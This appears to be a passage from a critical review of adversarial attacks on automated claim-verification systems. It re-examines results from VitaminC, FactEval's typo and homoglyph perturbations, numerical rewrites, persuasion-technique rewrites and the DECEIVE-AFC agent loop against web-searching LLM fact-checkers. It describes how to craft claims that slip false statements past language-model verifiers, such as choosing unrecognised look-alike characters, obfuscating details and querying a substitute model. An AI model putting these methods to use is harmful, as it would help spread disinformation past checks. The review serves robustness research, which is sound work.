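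The hardest test was ANLI, a set of inference examples that people wrote over three rounds to fool a model. ANLI's makers retrained the model between rounds. Training on VitaminC raised accuracy on ANLI from 36.03% to 40.31%. Guessing among the three possible answers gives about 33%.

The claim verification experiments lacked ANLI's repeated rounds. They tested all of the treated verifiers on fixed test sets, and no attacker searched the treated verifiers for new weaknesses. The verifiers' scores are therefore probably higher than they would be against an attacker who could adapt.

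### The cost on ordinary claims

The accuracy that defences lose on ordinary claims varies more than the accuracy they gain against attacks. Plain fine-tuning lowered accuracy on ordinary claims by eight points. Reweighting lowered it by 1.6 points for BERT and 4.8 for ESIM, which gained only 3.4 points on the Symmetric pairs. Training on VitaminC alone cut ALBERT-xlarge's accuracy on FEVER from 96.47% to 75.99%, but adding FEVER's own claims back to the training data reduced the loss to 0.4 points.

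Product of experts appears not to reduce accuracy on ordinary claims. *Learning from others' mistakes* gives its accuracy on them as 84.46%, which would be a loss of 1.5 points, but Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues report 86.46%. Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment and got 86.50%, so 86.46% is probably right.

A small drop on FEVER's test set isn't always a bad sign, because the test claims contain the same cues as the training claims. A model that stops using those cues should lose some of the points it got from them. Schuster and colleagues explain the drop after reweighting this way. Their explanation is reasonable for a drop of one or two points, but it doesn't account for a model that no longer answers NOT ENOUGH INFO when it should.

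### How many attacks have a defence

Liu and colleagues count 53 published attacks on fact-checking systems and find that defences address only 13 of them. Defences address 10 of the 38 attacks on claims alone.

Even this count overstates how many attacks have an effective defence. Hidey and colleagues tried to defend against seven of the ten after FEVER 2.0, but their changes did not raise the score on multi-hop or multi-hop temporal claims. The survey lists the temporal attack as having a defence but elsewhere calls it unsolved.

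The other three attacks are the templates, learned rules and WordNet paraphrases that Thorne and colleagues tested in 2019. The survey credits CLEVER with a defence against all three, and Xu and colleagues cite the 2019 study as the source of their Adversarial set. But that set has 766 claims, close to two thirds of the 1,174 released for the FEVER 2.0 contest, which is about what should remain after removing the claims labelled NOT ENOUGH INFO. If the set comes from the contest, as the set of the same name in the VitaminC paper does, CLEVER's result provides little evidence about how well it handles those three attacks.

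Liu and colleagues also report CLEVER's gain on adversarial claims as about 10 points, but the published 10.35% is a relative improvement. The absolute gain is 6.4 points.

### Defences for language models

The newest defence in the survey's table dates from 2024, and the methods compared above were tested on BERT, its relatives and older models. These methods may matter less for an LLM verifier that works from a prompt. Such a model hasn't been fine-tuned on FEVER's labels, so it is probably less likely to treat "did not" as a sign of falsehood. It may instead rely on what it learned in training over the evidence it is given.

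In an early test, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay prompted GPT-3 with a few worked examples. It adjusted its verdicts to changed evidence much less reliably than their far smaller VitaminC models did. GPT-3 is now very old, so the result is a poor guide to current models.

Language models can also be trained on contrasting examples. *Mining the Explainability and Generalization* (2024) adds claims made with RACE to its data and then applies direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer a good response to a bad one. The paper argues that one good and one bad response per example are too few to learn from, so it selects more responses by difficulty.

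In 2025, Seo, Han and colleagues similarly trained a Llama model on synthetic multi-hop claims, and it too improved mostly on the kind of claim that the training targeted.

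## Small perturbations tested on language models

Mamta and Cocarascu built FactEval to test whether verifiers, including language models, misjudge a claim after a very small change, such as a typing error or an accent added to a letter. They altered FEVER's 9,999 test claims, which are split equally among the three labels, and left the evidence unchanged. The models were given this evidence and did not have to retrieve it.

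### Seventeen ways to alter a claim

Some of FactEval's 17 changes affect whole words. They write digits as words, replace adjectives with synonyms, make or undo contractions, repeat words or phrases, break subject-verb agreement, or spell words as they sound ("wasss" for "was"). Others swap, double, insert or delete letters, or replace them with characters that look similar. One of these is LEET, an online style that uses digits and symbols as letters. Phonetic spelling, look-alike characters and LEET each have a light version that alters 25% of the words or characters and a heavy one that alters 50%, which brings the total to 20 tests.

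The first altered claim below is from the paper, and the others apply its rules to the same claim, which is false:

| Change | "LinkedIn is based in Russia" becomes |
|---|---|
| Swapped letters | Liknedin is based in russia |
| Look-alike characters | LińkedIn is baṡed in Ruṡsia |
| LEET | L1nk3dIn is b4sed in Russ14 |
| Shuffled words | LinkedIn based is Russia in |
| Added tautology | LinkedIn is based in Russia and true is true and true is true and true is true |

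### How a typo changes what the model receives

A language model receives numbered tokens instead of letters. BERT's tokenizer starts at the beginning of a word, takes the longest piece in its vocabulary that fits, and repeats this with the rest of the word. Suppose the vocabulary contains "russia", "rus", "is" and "a". The tokenizer turns "russia" into a single token but splits the misspelling "rusisa" into "rus", "is" and "a", so the two spellings have no token in common even though they use the same letters.

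Look-alike characters can do more damage. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) explains that a Cyrillic "а" looks the same as a Latin "a" but has a different character code, so swapping them can turn a common token into a rare or unknown one. Many newer tokenizers break unfamiliar characters into bytes instead of using an unknown token, but the model still receives an unusual sequence.

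This matters to a verifier because the evidence still has the normal spelling. The model has to match "rus", "is", "a" in the claim with "russia" in the evidence. If it can't, the evidence seems to be about something else, and NOT ENOUGH INFO becomes a sensible answer.

A typo changes both the letters and how the tokenizer splits them. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) separates the two effects by also testing unaltered text split into different tokens. FactEval has no such test, so it can't show how much of the damage each change causes.

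### Results by model and prompt

Mamta and Cocarascu fine-tuned BERT on FEVER and prompted three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma. The zero-shot prompt contained only instructions, the few-shot prompt added two labelled examples of each verdict, and the chain-of-thought prompt added "Think step by step" to the instructions. Each cell gives accuracy, with the published attack success rate in brackets.

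| Model and prompt | Unaltered | Number words | Phonetic, heavy | Swapped letters | Look-alikes, heavy | LEET, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 94.0% | 81.6% (13%) | 64.0% (28%) | 71.9% (23%) | 70.9% (25%) | 48.7% (48%) |
| Llama, zero-shot | 57.4% | 47.2% (18%) | 39.6% (31%) | 39.1% (32%) | 47.5% (17%) | 37.5% (35%) |
| Llama, few-shot | 66.6% | 63.2% (5%) | 60.9% (7%) | 47.6% (29%) | 51.2% (23%) | 38.2% (43%) |
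| Mistral, zero-shot | 72.7% | 70.2% (2%) | 65.0% (10%) | 65.7% (10%) | 62.6% (14%) | 46.6% (36%) |
| Mistral, few-shot | 83.8% | 81.8% (2%) | 78.0% (6%) | 74.6% (11%) | 69.7% (17%) | 43.0% (49%) |
| Mistral, chain of thought | 81.1% | 75.9% (6%) | 74.2% (8%) | 71.9% (11%) | 65.3% (20%) | 42.7% (47%) |
| Gemma, zero-shot | 77.4% | 74.7% (3%) | 70.4% (9%) | 70.4% (9%) | 66.7% (14%) | 50.9% (34%) |
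| Gemma, few-shot | 61.3% | 49.2% (8%) | 55.9% (7%) | 56.4% (8%) | 54.2% (11%) | 44.3% (28%) |
| Gemma, chain of thought | 72.1% | 66.3% (7%) | 65.4% (9%) | 62.9% (13%) | 57.1% (21%) | 44.3% (39%) |

Heavy LEET did the most harm in every row except zero-shot Llama, where shuffling the words did slightly more (38%). According to the paper, look-alike characters and LEET were the most damaging changes for all zero-shot and few-shot models, but for zero-shot Llama, light look-alike changes had the lowest success rate of the 20 tests.

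Most of the published success rates equal the relative fall in accuracy. On light LEET, for example, BERT's accuracy fell from 94.01% to 51.67%, and (94.01 − 51.67)/94.01 gives the published rate of 45.0%. New correct answers offset new errors in this calculation, so the true success rate is probably somewhat higher.

The attack success rate can also make a better prompt look worse. Chain of thought raised Mistral's accuracy on claims with swapped letters from 65.7% to 71.9%, but the attack success rate rose from 10% to 11% because accuracy on unaltered claims had risen even more. Labelled examples helped Llama and Mistral on most changes, but they lowered Llama's accuracy on claims with an added tautology from 44.7% to 41.2%.

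The paper gives no attack results for Llama with chain of thought, but the subgroup scores imply an accuracy of about 47% on unaltered claims, ten points below zero-shot. It is unclear whether examples helped Gemma. The table above lists 77.4% as Gemma's zero-shot score, but the subgroup results average to exactly that figure for few-shot, so one of the two tables seems to have its columns swapped.

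### Part of the drop may come from the test sets

BERT's accuracy fell from 94.0% to between 81.2% and 81.8% under each of six changes to the claims, including contractions, synonyms and number words. Many claims contain nothing for these changes to alter. For the number-word change to lower accuracy by 12 points, BERT would have to get more than 1,200 additional claims wrong, but only about 1,800 of the test claims mention a date or time. The altered test sets therefore probably differ from the original in some other way the paper doesn't mention.

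Comparing the changes with one another is safer. Writing out contractions should hardly affect FEVER's claims, so BERT's 81.8% on that test can serve as a baseline. BERT scored 10 points lower than this with swapped letters, 18 lower with heavy phonetic spelling and 33 lower with heavy LEET. Spelling changes clearly lowered BERT's score, but the evidence that synonyms or number words do so is weak.

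### BERT against the language models

Mamta and Cocarascu conclude that Mistral and Gemma were more robust than BERT, and that BERT was more robust than Llama. The first claim mostly fits their results. Few-shot Mistral started ten points behind BERT but still beat it on typos, phonetic spelling and swapped letters. The second claim is wrong for few-shot Llama, which had a lower attack success rate than BERT in 17 of the 20 tests.

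Llama was still less accurate than BERT on every altered test set. Its accuracy could fall less before reaching the 33% expected from guessing. Zero-shot Llama would reach that level after losing 42% of its accuracy, and BERT after losing 65%.

The comparison also can't separate the effect of model type from the effect of training, because only BERT was trained on FEVER's claims. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) makes a fairer comparison by fine-tuning BERT and Gemma models on the same tasks. The Gemma models were slightly more accurate on unaltered text, which suggests that BERT's large lead in FactEval comes from its training.

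### Noisy input or shortcuts?

Most of these errors look like failures to recognise words. The paper prints four supported or refuted claims, altered with look-alike characters, that all three models misjudged. Ten of the 12 wrong verdicts were NOT ENOUGH INFO, as one would expect if the models no longer recognised the names. But the examples are few and hand-picked, and the paper doesn't break down the full results by label.

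Retraining BERT on altered claims gave a similar picture. Accuracy on light LEET rose from 51.7% to 79.0%, and on heavy phonetic spelling from 64.0% to 78.6%. But accuracy on swapped letters stayed at 71.9%, and on doubled, inserted and deleted letters it rose by less than a point. LEET, phonetic spelling and look-alikes follow fixed dictionaries, so a model can learn that "3" often means "e". Random typos keep producing new token sequences. (Each retrained model faced the same change it had trained on, so these gains don't show wider robustness.)

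The shuffled claims are a better test for shortcuts. BERT judged 73.2% of them correctly, compared with 59.9% for few-shot Mistral. A verifier that mainly checks which words the claim and evidence share would also do well on these claims. How much BERT relied on word overlap is uncertain, because the paper prints only one example of a shuffled claim, and it moves a single word.

Mamta and Cocarascu didn't test whether people could still read the claims. Most readers would understand "Liknedin is based in russia", but heavy LEET may be harder to read. Ou and colleagues note that people also struggle with heavily distorted claims. They used four of the changes as baselines against systems that search the web and saw success rates of 4% to 12%.

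Some perturbations change the fact a claim states. In one printed example, swapping two digits changes the release year of the album *No Way Out* from 1997 to 1979. Llama correctly answers REFUTED, but the paper keeps the label SUPPORTED and counts this as a successful attack. Readers can usually recover a misspelled word from its remaining letters, but they can't infer the right digit from a wrong one. Shuffling could also change the fact, for example by producing "Russia is based in LinkedIn".

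The attacks could also have been stronger. FactEval picks words at random, and the paper suggests that future work could target the words that matter most to the model's decision.

### Subgroups of claims

Mamta and Cocarascu also compared accuracy on unaltered claims about different kinds of people and subjects. Llama and Mistral were more accurate on claims without dates or times under every prompt, by as much as 11 points for few-shot Llama. Mamta and Cocarascu say this is true of all the models, but Gemma was slightly more accurate on claims with dates under two of its three prompts.

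Accuracy was usually highest on positively worded claims. This may be due more to labels than to sentiment. FEVER's false claims often contain negative phrases such as "failed to", so a model that tends to predict SUPPORTED would do better on positive claims. The paper doesn't balance the labels within each sentiment group.

Scores on claims about men and women differed by at most four points. Scores varied much more between nationalities. Zero-shot Llama scored 60.9% on claims about British people and 36.6% on claims about Mexicans. But the Mexican group had only 41 claims, so chance alone could shift that score by about 15 points either way. This is too little data to establish a bias against any nationality.

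### Tests on newer models

FactEval tested language models that were small when the paper appeared in April 2025 and are now far behind the best. The ranking, the effects of the three prompts and the sizes of the drops apply only to those models. As of December 2026, no one seems to have published results for a leading model on the full set of changes, but several studies cover parts of it.

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models handle typos better. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested 18 open models with realistic keyboard errors and found that neither a larger model nor more examples in the prompt guaranteed robustness. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), a model with 0.8 billion parameters changed 16% of its answers when 20% of characters had typos, while one with 9 billion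 changed 6%.

The smaller model lost 12 points on an inference task similar to claim verification but was stable on medical case descriptions, which contain enough clues that some remain intact despite the typos. A short claim may name its subject only once, so the model has fewer other clues to use if a typo changes that name.

Look-alike characters can still fool language models. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) found that popular chat models recognise many of them, but an attacker can ask a model about each candidate and keep one it fails to recognise. One version of the digit 7 was easy for people to read but fooled most of the models. Choosing characters this way is much more deliberate than FactEval's random replacements.

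The best tests of leading models concern numbers. In *NumPert* (2025), Aarnes and Setty changed how numbers were expressed in true claims, keeping the claims true, and gave the models the evidence along with the claims. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026), they repeated the test on GPT-5.4 Pro with nearly the same claims.

| Model | Original | Digits as words | Rounded, with "about" | Given as a range |
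|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 80.3% | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.7% | 79.8% | 60.7% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 71.5% | 71.8% | 68.2% | 61.7% |
| GPT-5 | 76.2% | 77.0% | 75.3% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 78.1% | 81.4% | 77.0% | 82.4% |

Writing numbers as words instead of digits made little difference to any of the models. Vaguer numbers, such as "between 20 and 30 percent" where the evidence says 25, misled the older models but had little effect on GPT-5 and none on GPT-5.4 Pro.

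GPT-5.4 Pro often failed on two other changes. It gave the expected answer, "false", only 17% of the time when a program replaced the number in a true claim with "#" signs, and 39% of the time when the program put a minus sign in front of a percentage. The "false" labels are doubtful, because a claim with a hidden number isn't false and a reader might take a stray minus sign for a dash.

Adding examples of altered claims to the prompt had mixed effects here too. Qwen3-32B's score on hidden numbers rose from 16% to 68%, but its accuracy on ordinary true claims fell from 84% to 79%. Some of the gain may just come from the model answering "false" more often.

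Aarnes and Setty (2026) also separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the model. They made true claims false by replacing a number with a different one written in words, such as "3.5%" with "six percent". Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B rejected 70% of these claims, counting only answers in the required format. After fine-tuning on ordinary claims, it rejected 7%, even though it accepted 96% of the original true claims. Fine-tuning had taught it the shortcut of approving familiar-looking claims without checking the number.

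Training on altered numbers raised the figure to 96%, but the model seems to have learned a new shortcut. It accepted "$24.9 million" as evidence for a claim that something grossed "more than $25 million", apparently because the two numbers were close. On number claims from VitaminC, it scored 78%, compared with 91% for the model without this training.

### From one dataset to another

A verifier can also fail on unaltered claims if they come from an unfamiliar source. Usmanova and colleagues compared systems on general claims from the web (AVeriTeC), expert-written biomedical claims (SciFact), social media posts about climate (ClimateCheck) and climate claims checked against Wikipedia (ClimateFEVER). These are macro-F1 scores:

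| System | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer, fine-tuned, claim only | 37.8% | 43.8% | 60.7% | 29.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, claim only | 43.4% | 39.3% | 44.8% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, retrieved evidence | 43.2% | 44.9% | 32.0% | 34.7% |
| SANCTUARY, retrieved evidence | 48.2% | 70.0% | 31.4% | 38.9% |

SANCTUARY, the runner-up in the 2025 AVeriTeC contest, had the best score on three datasets but fell far behind Longformer on ClimateCheck. A good result on one dataset is therefore a poor predictor of results on another. We can't tell from this study whether fine-tuned verifiers generalize to new datasets better than prompted ones, because the team trained Longformer separately for each dataset and gave it no evidence. Testing this properly would require training a verifier on one dataset and evaluating it on the other three.

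The team also tested Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, on 63 AVeriTeC claims. It judged 87.3% correctly with gold evidence, 81.0% with no evidence and 38.1% with evidence from a simple word-matching retriever. The high score without evidence may partly reflect memory, since fact-checking sites had already published verdicts on these claims. Still, the model's accuracy was 43 percentage points lower with the retrieved evidence than with none. A misspelled name may therefore do more harm by leading the retriever to the wrong page than by confusing the verifier, but Usmanova and colleagues didn't test this because they altered no claims.

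## Rewrites that use persuasion techniques

Disinformation often relies on rhetoric, such as appeals to patriotism or attacks on a critic's character. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether rhetoric also misleads verifiers. They had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rewrite claims from FEVER and FEVEROUS, a later dataset with longer claims and evidence that includes tables and lists. The rewrites were supposed to keep the facts of the original claims, and the evidence stayed the same.

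The targets were RoBERTa, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, all fine-tuned on the original claims. The team left out claims labelled NOT ENOUGH INFO, so the verifiers could only classify claims as true or false.

The rewrites used 23 techniques in six groups: attacking a person's reputation, justifying a claim by appealing to authority or popularity, distracting from the claim, oversimplifying it, calling on the reader to act or stop thinking, and manipulating the wording. According to *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (2026), this list extends an earlier one of 18 techniques, and its makers used it to annotate about 1,700 news articles in six languages.

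A trained annotator checked 30 rewrites per technique against the gold evidence, without seeing the original claims. The team kept a technique only if more than 80% of its rewrites still had the original label. Eight techniques failed, including all three kinds of oversimplification. Appeals to fear did worst, with two of 30 rewrites keeping their label, presumably because a warning about consequences adds a claim that the evidence doesn't cover. Rewrites using the remaining 15 techniques kept their label 90.2% of the time on average.

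### One random technique or the worst of fifteen

The blind attacker picks one of the 15 techniques at random and knows nothing about the verifier. Its score is the average over all the rewrites. The oracle attacker can query the verifier, and uses whichever rewrite of a claim does the most damage. Leite and colleagues define its choice as

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x' \in V} L(x',E), \qquad L(x',E) = \begin{cases} 1-f(x',E) & \text{if the claim is true} \\ f(x',E) & \text{if the claim is false} \end{cases}$$

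Here $V$ is the set of rewrites, $E$ is the evidence, and $f$ is the verifier's probability that the claim is true.

Suppose the verifier gives five rewrites of a false claim probabilities of 0.03, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.70. Only the last passes as true. The blind attacker succeeds one time in five on this claim, and the oracle succeeds every time.

These are the verifiers' accuracies with gold evidence:

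| Attack | RoBERTa, FEVER | RoBERTa, FEVEROUS | Llama, FEVER | Llama, FEVEROUS | Mistral, FEVER | Mistral, FEVEROUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3% | 89.4% | 90.3% | 85.0% | 91.4% | 88.6% |
| Neutral paraphrase | 91.2% | 88.2% | 86.7% | 83.8% | 87.6% | 88.1% |
| Synonym substitution | 84.5% | 85.7% | 81.5% | 82.1% | 83.3% | 86.4% |
| Persuasion, blind | 76.4% | 72.6% | 76.1% | 76.5% | 76.0% | 76.5% |
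| Persuasion, oracle | 16.4% | 25.0% | 12.7% | 35.4% | 15.0% | 21.6% |

Qwen also wrote the neutral paraphrases, which lowered RoBERTa's score on FEVER by only three points. Most of the damage in the blind attack must therefore come from the rhetoric and not from having a language model reword the claim. Extra length doesn't explain the damage either, because rewrites that brought up an unrelated topic were about ten tokens longer than the originals but got almost no false claims past RoBERTa.

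Leite and colleagues write that persuasion reduces accuracy more than twice as much as earlier attacks do. With gold evidence, this is true on FEVEROUS but not on FEVER, where blind persuasion lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by 17.9 points and synonyms lowered it by 9.8.

Shortcuts learned from FEVER are probably not the main cause, because Llama's accuracy fell in much the same way when the team prompted it without fine-tuning, from 89.3% on FEVER to 77.1% under the blind attack and 15.3% under the oracle attack. None of the verifiers had more than 8 billion parameters, though, so the results may not hold for the best models of 2026.

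### False claims that pass and true claims that fail

The overall accuracy combines two errors with very different consequences. This table gives RoBERTa's errors as a share of the claims it had judged correctly before the attack:

| Error | FEVER, claim only | FEVER, gold evidence | FEVEROUS, claim only | FEVEROUS, gold evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim passes, blind | 30.6% | 7.0% | 31.8% | 3.9% |
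| True claim fails, blind | 21.7% | 39.2% | 29.9% | 44.9% |
| False claim passes, oracle | 99.6% | 75.9% | 99.7% | 43.4% |
| True claim fails, oracle | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

(The paper's text puts the blind failure rate for true claims above 44% on both datasets, but its table gives 39.2% for FEVER.)

When RoBERTa was given gold evidence, rewriting false claims with randomly chosen persuasion techniques rarely made it accept them. About 85% of its new errors on FEVER were true claims that it rejected after the rewrite. The attack would therefore do little to help spread falsehoods, but true statements that use slogans could be flagged as false.

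Access to evidence seems to cause this imbalance. A claim-only model, which has nothing to compare the claim with, accepted nearly a third of the rewritten false claims. A verifier with evidence usually still detected the contradiction, but it rejected many true claims that no longer closely matched their evidence.

Some of those rejections are defensible. One rewrite says that everyone is celebrating the song "One Dance" as Drake's first number one in a certain number of countries. Even if the number were right, the evidence would not show that everyone is celebrating. The annotator was told to judge only the central assertion, but RoBERTa was trained only on FEVER's claims, which seldom contain rhetoric to disregard.

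Llama and Mistral were instructed to focus on the core factual proposition, but each still lost about 15 points on FEVER. Their errors may have been split more evenly between true and false claims than RoBERTa's. The paper breaks down the errors only for RoBERTa, but Llama's accuracy and macro-F1 under the blind attack on FEVER are almost identical, at 76.1% and 76.0%. On a test set with equal numbers of true and false claims, scores this close mean that Llama's error rates on the two differ by less than 20 points.

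The results are harder to apply to a real fact-checker because RoBERTa had no NOT ENOUGH INFO option. With that option, it might have given this milder verdict to some of the true claims it classified as false. It might also have given it to some false claims, which could be enough for them to avoid a warning label, so the 7% may understate how useful the attack is to a propagandist.

### Vagueness

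The techniques differed greatly in how many false claims they got past RoBERTa when it was given gold evidence. The table below shows these results and how much each technique lowered recall among the top five pages from BM25, a retriever that matches words. The last column gives the share of checked rewrites that did not keep their label.

| Technique | Effect on the claim | False claims passed, FEVER | False claims passed, FEVEROUS | Recall lost, FEVER (points) | Faulty rewrites |
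|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | Makes details vague | 38% | 15% | 53 | 6.7% |
| Repetition | Repeats part of the claim | 25% | 10% | 9 | 3.3% |
| Appeal to values | Links it to tradition, religion or ethics | 11% | 4% | 27 | 6.7% |
| Flag waving | Appeals to group pride | 10% | 6% | 16 | 6.7% |
| Slogan | Shortens it to a catchphrase | 7% | 18% | 29 | 10.0% |
| Appeal to authority | Adds an endorsement | 7% | 4% | 8 | 10.0% |
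| Appeal to popularity | Presents it as widely accepted | 5% | 6% | 9 | 10.0% |
| Loaded language | Adds emotional words | 4% | 3% | 14 | 10.0% |
| Name-calling | Adds an insulting label | 2% | 3% | 10 | 16.7% |
| Casting doubt | Questions someone's credibility | 1% | 3% | 12 | 6.7% |

With the other five techniques, at most 4% of false claims passed on either dataset. Obfuscation and repetition account for about half of the false FEVER claims that passed, and they are the least like ordinary propaganda. *A Cross-Domain Study of the Use of Persuasion Techniques in Online Disinformation* (2024), an earlier paper by the same four researchers, reports how often each technique appears in a large set of annotated news articles. Loaded language makes up 22% of the examples, name-calling 16% and doubt 13%. Sixteen techniques each make up at least 2%, and obfuscation is not one of them. The most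 common techniques were therefore among the least effective at getting false claims past a verifier with good evidence.

Vagueness works because it removes details that both parts of the system need. One false FEVEROUS claim is that Malaysian plover eggs incubate for 50 days, while the evidence gives about 30. The rewrite changes "50 days" to "approximately one and a half months" and replaces the bird's name with "the species".

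A retriever now has to find the plover's page from words such as "eggs" and "coastal". If it succeeds, the verifier has to convert a month and a half into about 45 days and determine whether "approximately" could include 30, instead of just comparing 50 with 30.

Kim and Allan tried removing names in FEVER 2.0, but the contest accepted too few of their claims to measure the effect. Obfuscation tests a similar idea on a much larger scale. It cut BM25's recall by 53 points on FEVER and 56 on FEVEROUS. Contriever, a retriever that compares meanings, lost 42 and 45 points. Repetition barely affected retrieval because it leaves the search terms in place.

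Leite and colleagues describe the combined effect as a complete failure of the pipeline, but they tested the retrievers and verifiers separately. They never gave a verifier the evidence that a retriever had found for a vague claim, so the size of the combined effect is unknown.

They attribute obfuscation's lower success on FEVEROUS (15%, compared with 38%) to richer evidence. FEVEROUS supplies about twice as many pieces of evidence per claim, but its claims are also three times as long, so a rewrite that blurs one detail may leave several others for the verifier to check. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

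Stronger models may handle the verdict step better. When Aarnes and Setty replaced exact figures with rounded numbers and ranges, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 Pro lost little or no accuracy. However, a better verifier won't help if the retriever can't find the relevant page.

Vague claims are hard for people too. *AmbiFC* (2021) gives the example that it is illegal in Illinois to record a conversation. This seems clear until one reads the evidence and notices that the claim doesn't say whether the recording is secret. In *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021) had annotators judge claims derived from search engine questions. Their agreement was only 0.361 on Fleiss' kappa, compared with 0.68 for FEVER, partly because the claims' intended meaning was often unclear.

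This raises doubt about whether vague rewrites are fair attacks. The annotator accepted 28 of the 30 obfuscated claims, but with only one annotator, we can't tell how much people would disagree. Another example turns the false claim that the ending of *Hannah and Her Sisters* is unrelated to Thanksgiving into a "nuanced disconnect from the holiday season", and it is hard to say what evidence would refute that. Under the stricter test in *AtomEval*, a rewrite that generalises a key detail doesn't count as a success.

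### Testing the oracle result

Much of the difference between the oracle and the blind attack comes from the oracle having 15 tries at each claim. If each technique passed false FEVER claims at its published rate and the techniques succeeded independently, at least one would succeed on about 74% of claims. The oracle's actual rate was 75.9%. That figure may be slightly high, because an overall accuracy of 16.4%, with almost every true claim rejected, implies that about 67% of false claims passed. On FEVEROUS the same calculation predicts 57%, more than the actual 43.4%, so there the techniques must often have succeeded on the same claims.

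The other attacks in the comparison had only one try per claim. If an attacker could make 15 independent synonym substitutions, each with a 10% chance of misleading RoBERTa, at least one would succeed for nearly 80% of claims. Real substitutions would succeed on the same claims more often than independent ones, so the total would be lower, but a fair comparison would give every attack the same number of tries.

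Choosing the worst of 15 rewrites also favours faulty ones. If a rewrite makes a true claim unverifiable, a verifier that can't answer NOT ENOUGH INFO may well label it false, and the oracle will then select that rewrite. At an average fault rate of 10%, a set of 15 contains about 1.5 faulty rewrites.

The appendix gives the share of rewrites that kept their label for each technique. If faults occur independently, the probability that all 15 rewrites of a claim are sound is the product of those shares:

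$$0.967 \times 0.933^5 \times 0.900^4 \times 0.867^4 \times 0.833 \approx 0.21$$

About 79% of claims would therefore have at least one faulty rewrite for the oracle to choose. Most of these faults make a claim unverifiable. By the same method, about 21% of claims would have a rewrite whose correct label had reversed, so the verifier would be right to change its verdict.

The faults may not be independent. Some claims are probably harder to rewrite than others, which would concentrate the faults in fewer claims. At the extreme, only about 17% of claims would have a faulty rewrite, which is the rate for name-calling alone. The percentages are also rough, since each comes from 30 rewrites. The team kept name-calling with 25 sound rewrites but dropped appeals to urgency with 24.

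A separate experiment suggests that the average fault rate is at least realistic. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) used a language model to check about 959,000 claims restated in five persuasive styles. Overall, 92% kept their main assertion, and the rate ranged from 80.8% for appeals to consensus to 97.2% for an authoritative tone.

The oracle could have chosen a faulty rewrite for 79% of claims, but it may often have chosen a sound one. Faults can't explain the oracle's success on true claims, because it made RoBERTa reject practically all of them, including the roughly 21% that should have had only sound rewrites.

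For false claims, the effect could be much larger. Faulty rewrites could account for all of the oracle's 75.9%, but the results for obfuscation make this unlikely. Obfuscation alone passed 38% of false FEVER claims, and only 6.7% of its checked rewrites were faulty. Even if every faulty rewrite passed, sound rewrites would still have passed about 31% of the claims. An oracle limited to sound rewrites would have passed between 31% and 76%. However, only 30 obfuscation rewrites were checked, so the true fault rate could be as high as 20%, which would lower the bottom of that range to 18%.

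These estimates also rely on the original labels being correct. One of the paper's examples of a successful attack starts with the claim that *Honeymoon* is Lana Del Rey's third major-label record, which the dataset labels false. The rewrite adds that "true fans of American music" must recognise this, and RoBERTa changes its verdict to true. But the evidence printed beside the example calls *Honeymoon* her fourth studio album and third major-label record, so the new verdict is correct on that point.

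## Attacks on language models that search the web

Leite and colleagues showed that vague wording could mislead a retriever and a verifier, but they tested the two separately. Ou and colleagues attacked complete systems in which a language model interprets the claim, searches the web, reads what it finds and gives a verdict. Their attack, DECEIVE-AFC, changes only the claim.

### Three ways to make a claim harder to check

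Some of the rewrites obscure the search terms by using rarer words, describing people and places instead of naming them, spreading the keywords over a longer sentence, or adding background that misdirects the search. Others make the claim harder to reason about with complicated grammar, double negatives, speculative phrasing, or true but irrelevant statements. A third group turns a simple fact into a multi-hop claim, as CUNLP did in FEVER 2.0.

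DECEIVE-AFC automates these ideas, most of which are old. Agents built on GPT-4o rewrite a claim, submit it to a fact-checker and revise the wording based on the response, for up to ten rounds. The fact-checker in these rounds is a substitute for the target systems, GPT-4o-search-preview, an OpenAI model with web search. Ou and colleagues then gave the finished claims to three other systems that the agents had never queried: HiSS, which splits a claim into parts and answers questions about each; LEMMA, which adds the results of several searches to the model's reasoning; and DEFAME, which chooses its tools and how far to search.

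The test set contains 1,642 real-world claims from the MOCHEG dataset, 817 positive and 825 negative. The team left out claims labelled NOT ENOUGH INFO, so random guessing would be about 50% accurate.

### Results on the substitute and the three targets

| System | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fall in points | Success rate | Success rate, character-level attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | 90.5% | 57.4% | 33.1 | 36.6% | not tested |
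| HiSS | 77.5% | 61.9% | 15.6 | 19.5% | 4.3% to 8.5% |
| LEMMA | 66.1% | 51.1% | 15.0 | 18.8% | 6.7% to 12.1% |
| DEFAME | 78.7% | 53.7% | 25.0 | 31.4% | 5.8% to 8.9% |

The substitute's success rate and its fall in accuracy describe the same errors. It judged 90.5% of the claims correctly at first, and the attack reversed 36.6% of those verdicts:

$$0.366 \times 90.5 = 33.1 \text{ points}, \qquad 90.5 - 33.1 = 57.4$$

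The match is exact only if none of the substitute's original errors became correct answers, which would be the case if the agents attacked only claims that the substitute had judged correctly.

The attack kept between half and six sevenths of its success rate when used against the other systems, which is good evidence that the rewrites don't just exploit quirks of one model. After the attack, LEMMA and DEFAME were barely more accurate than a coin toss.

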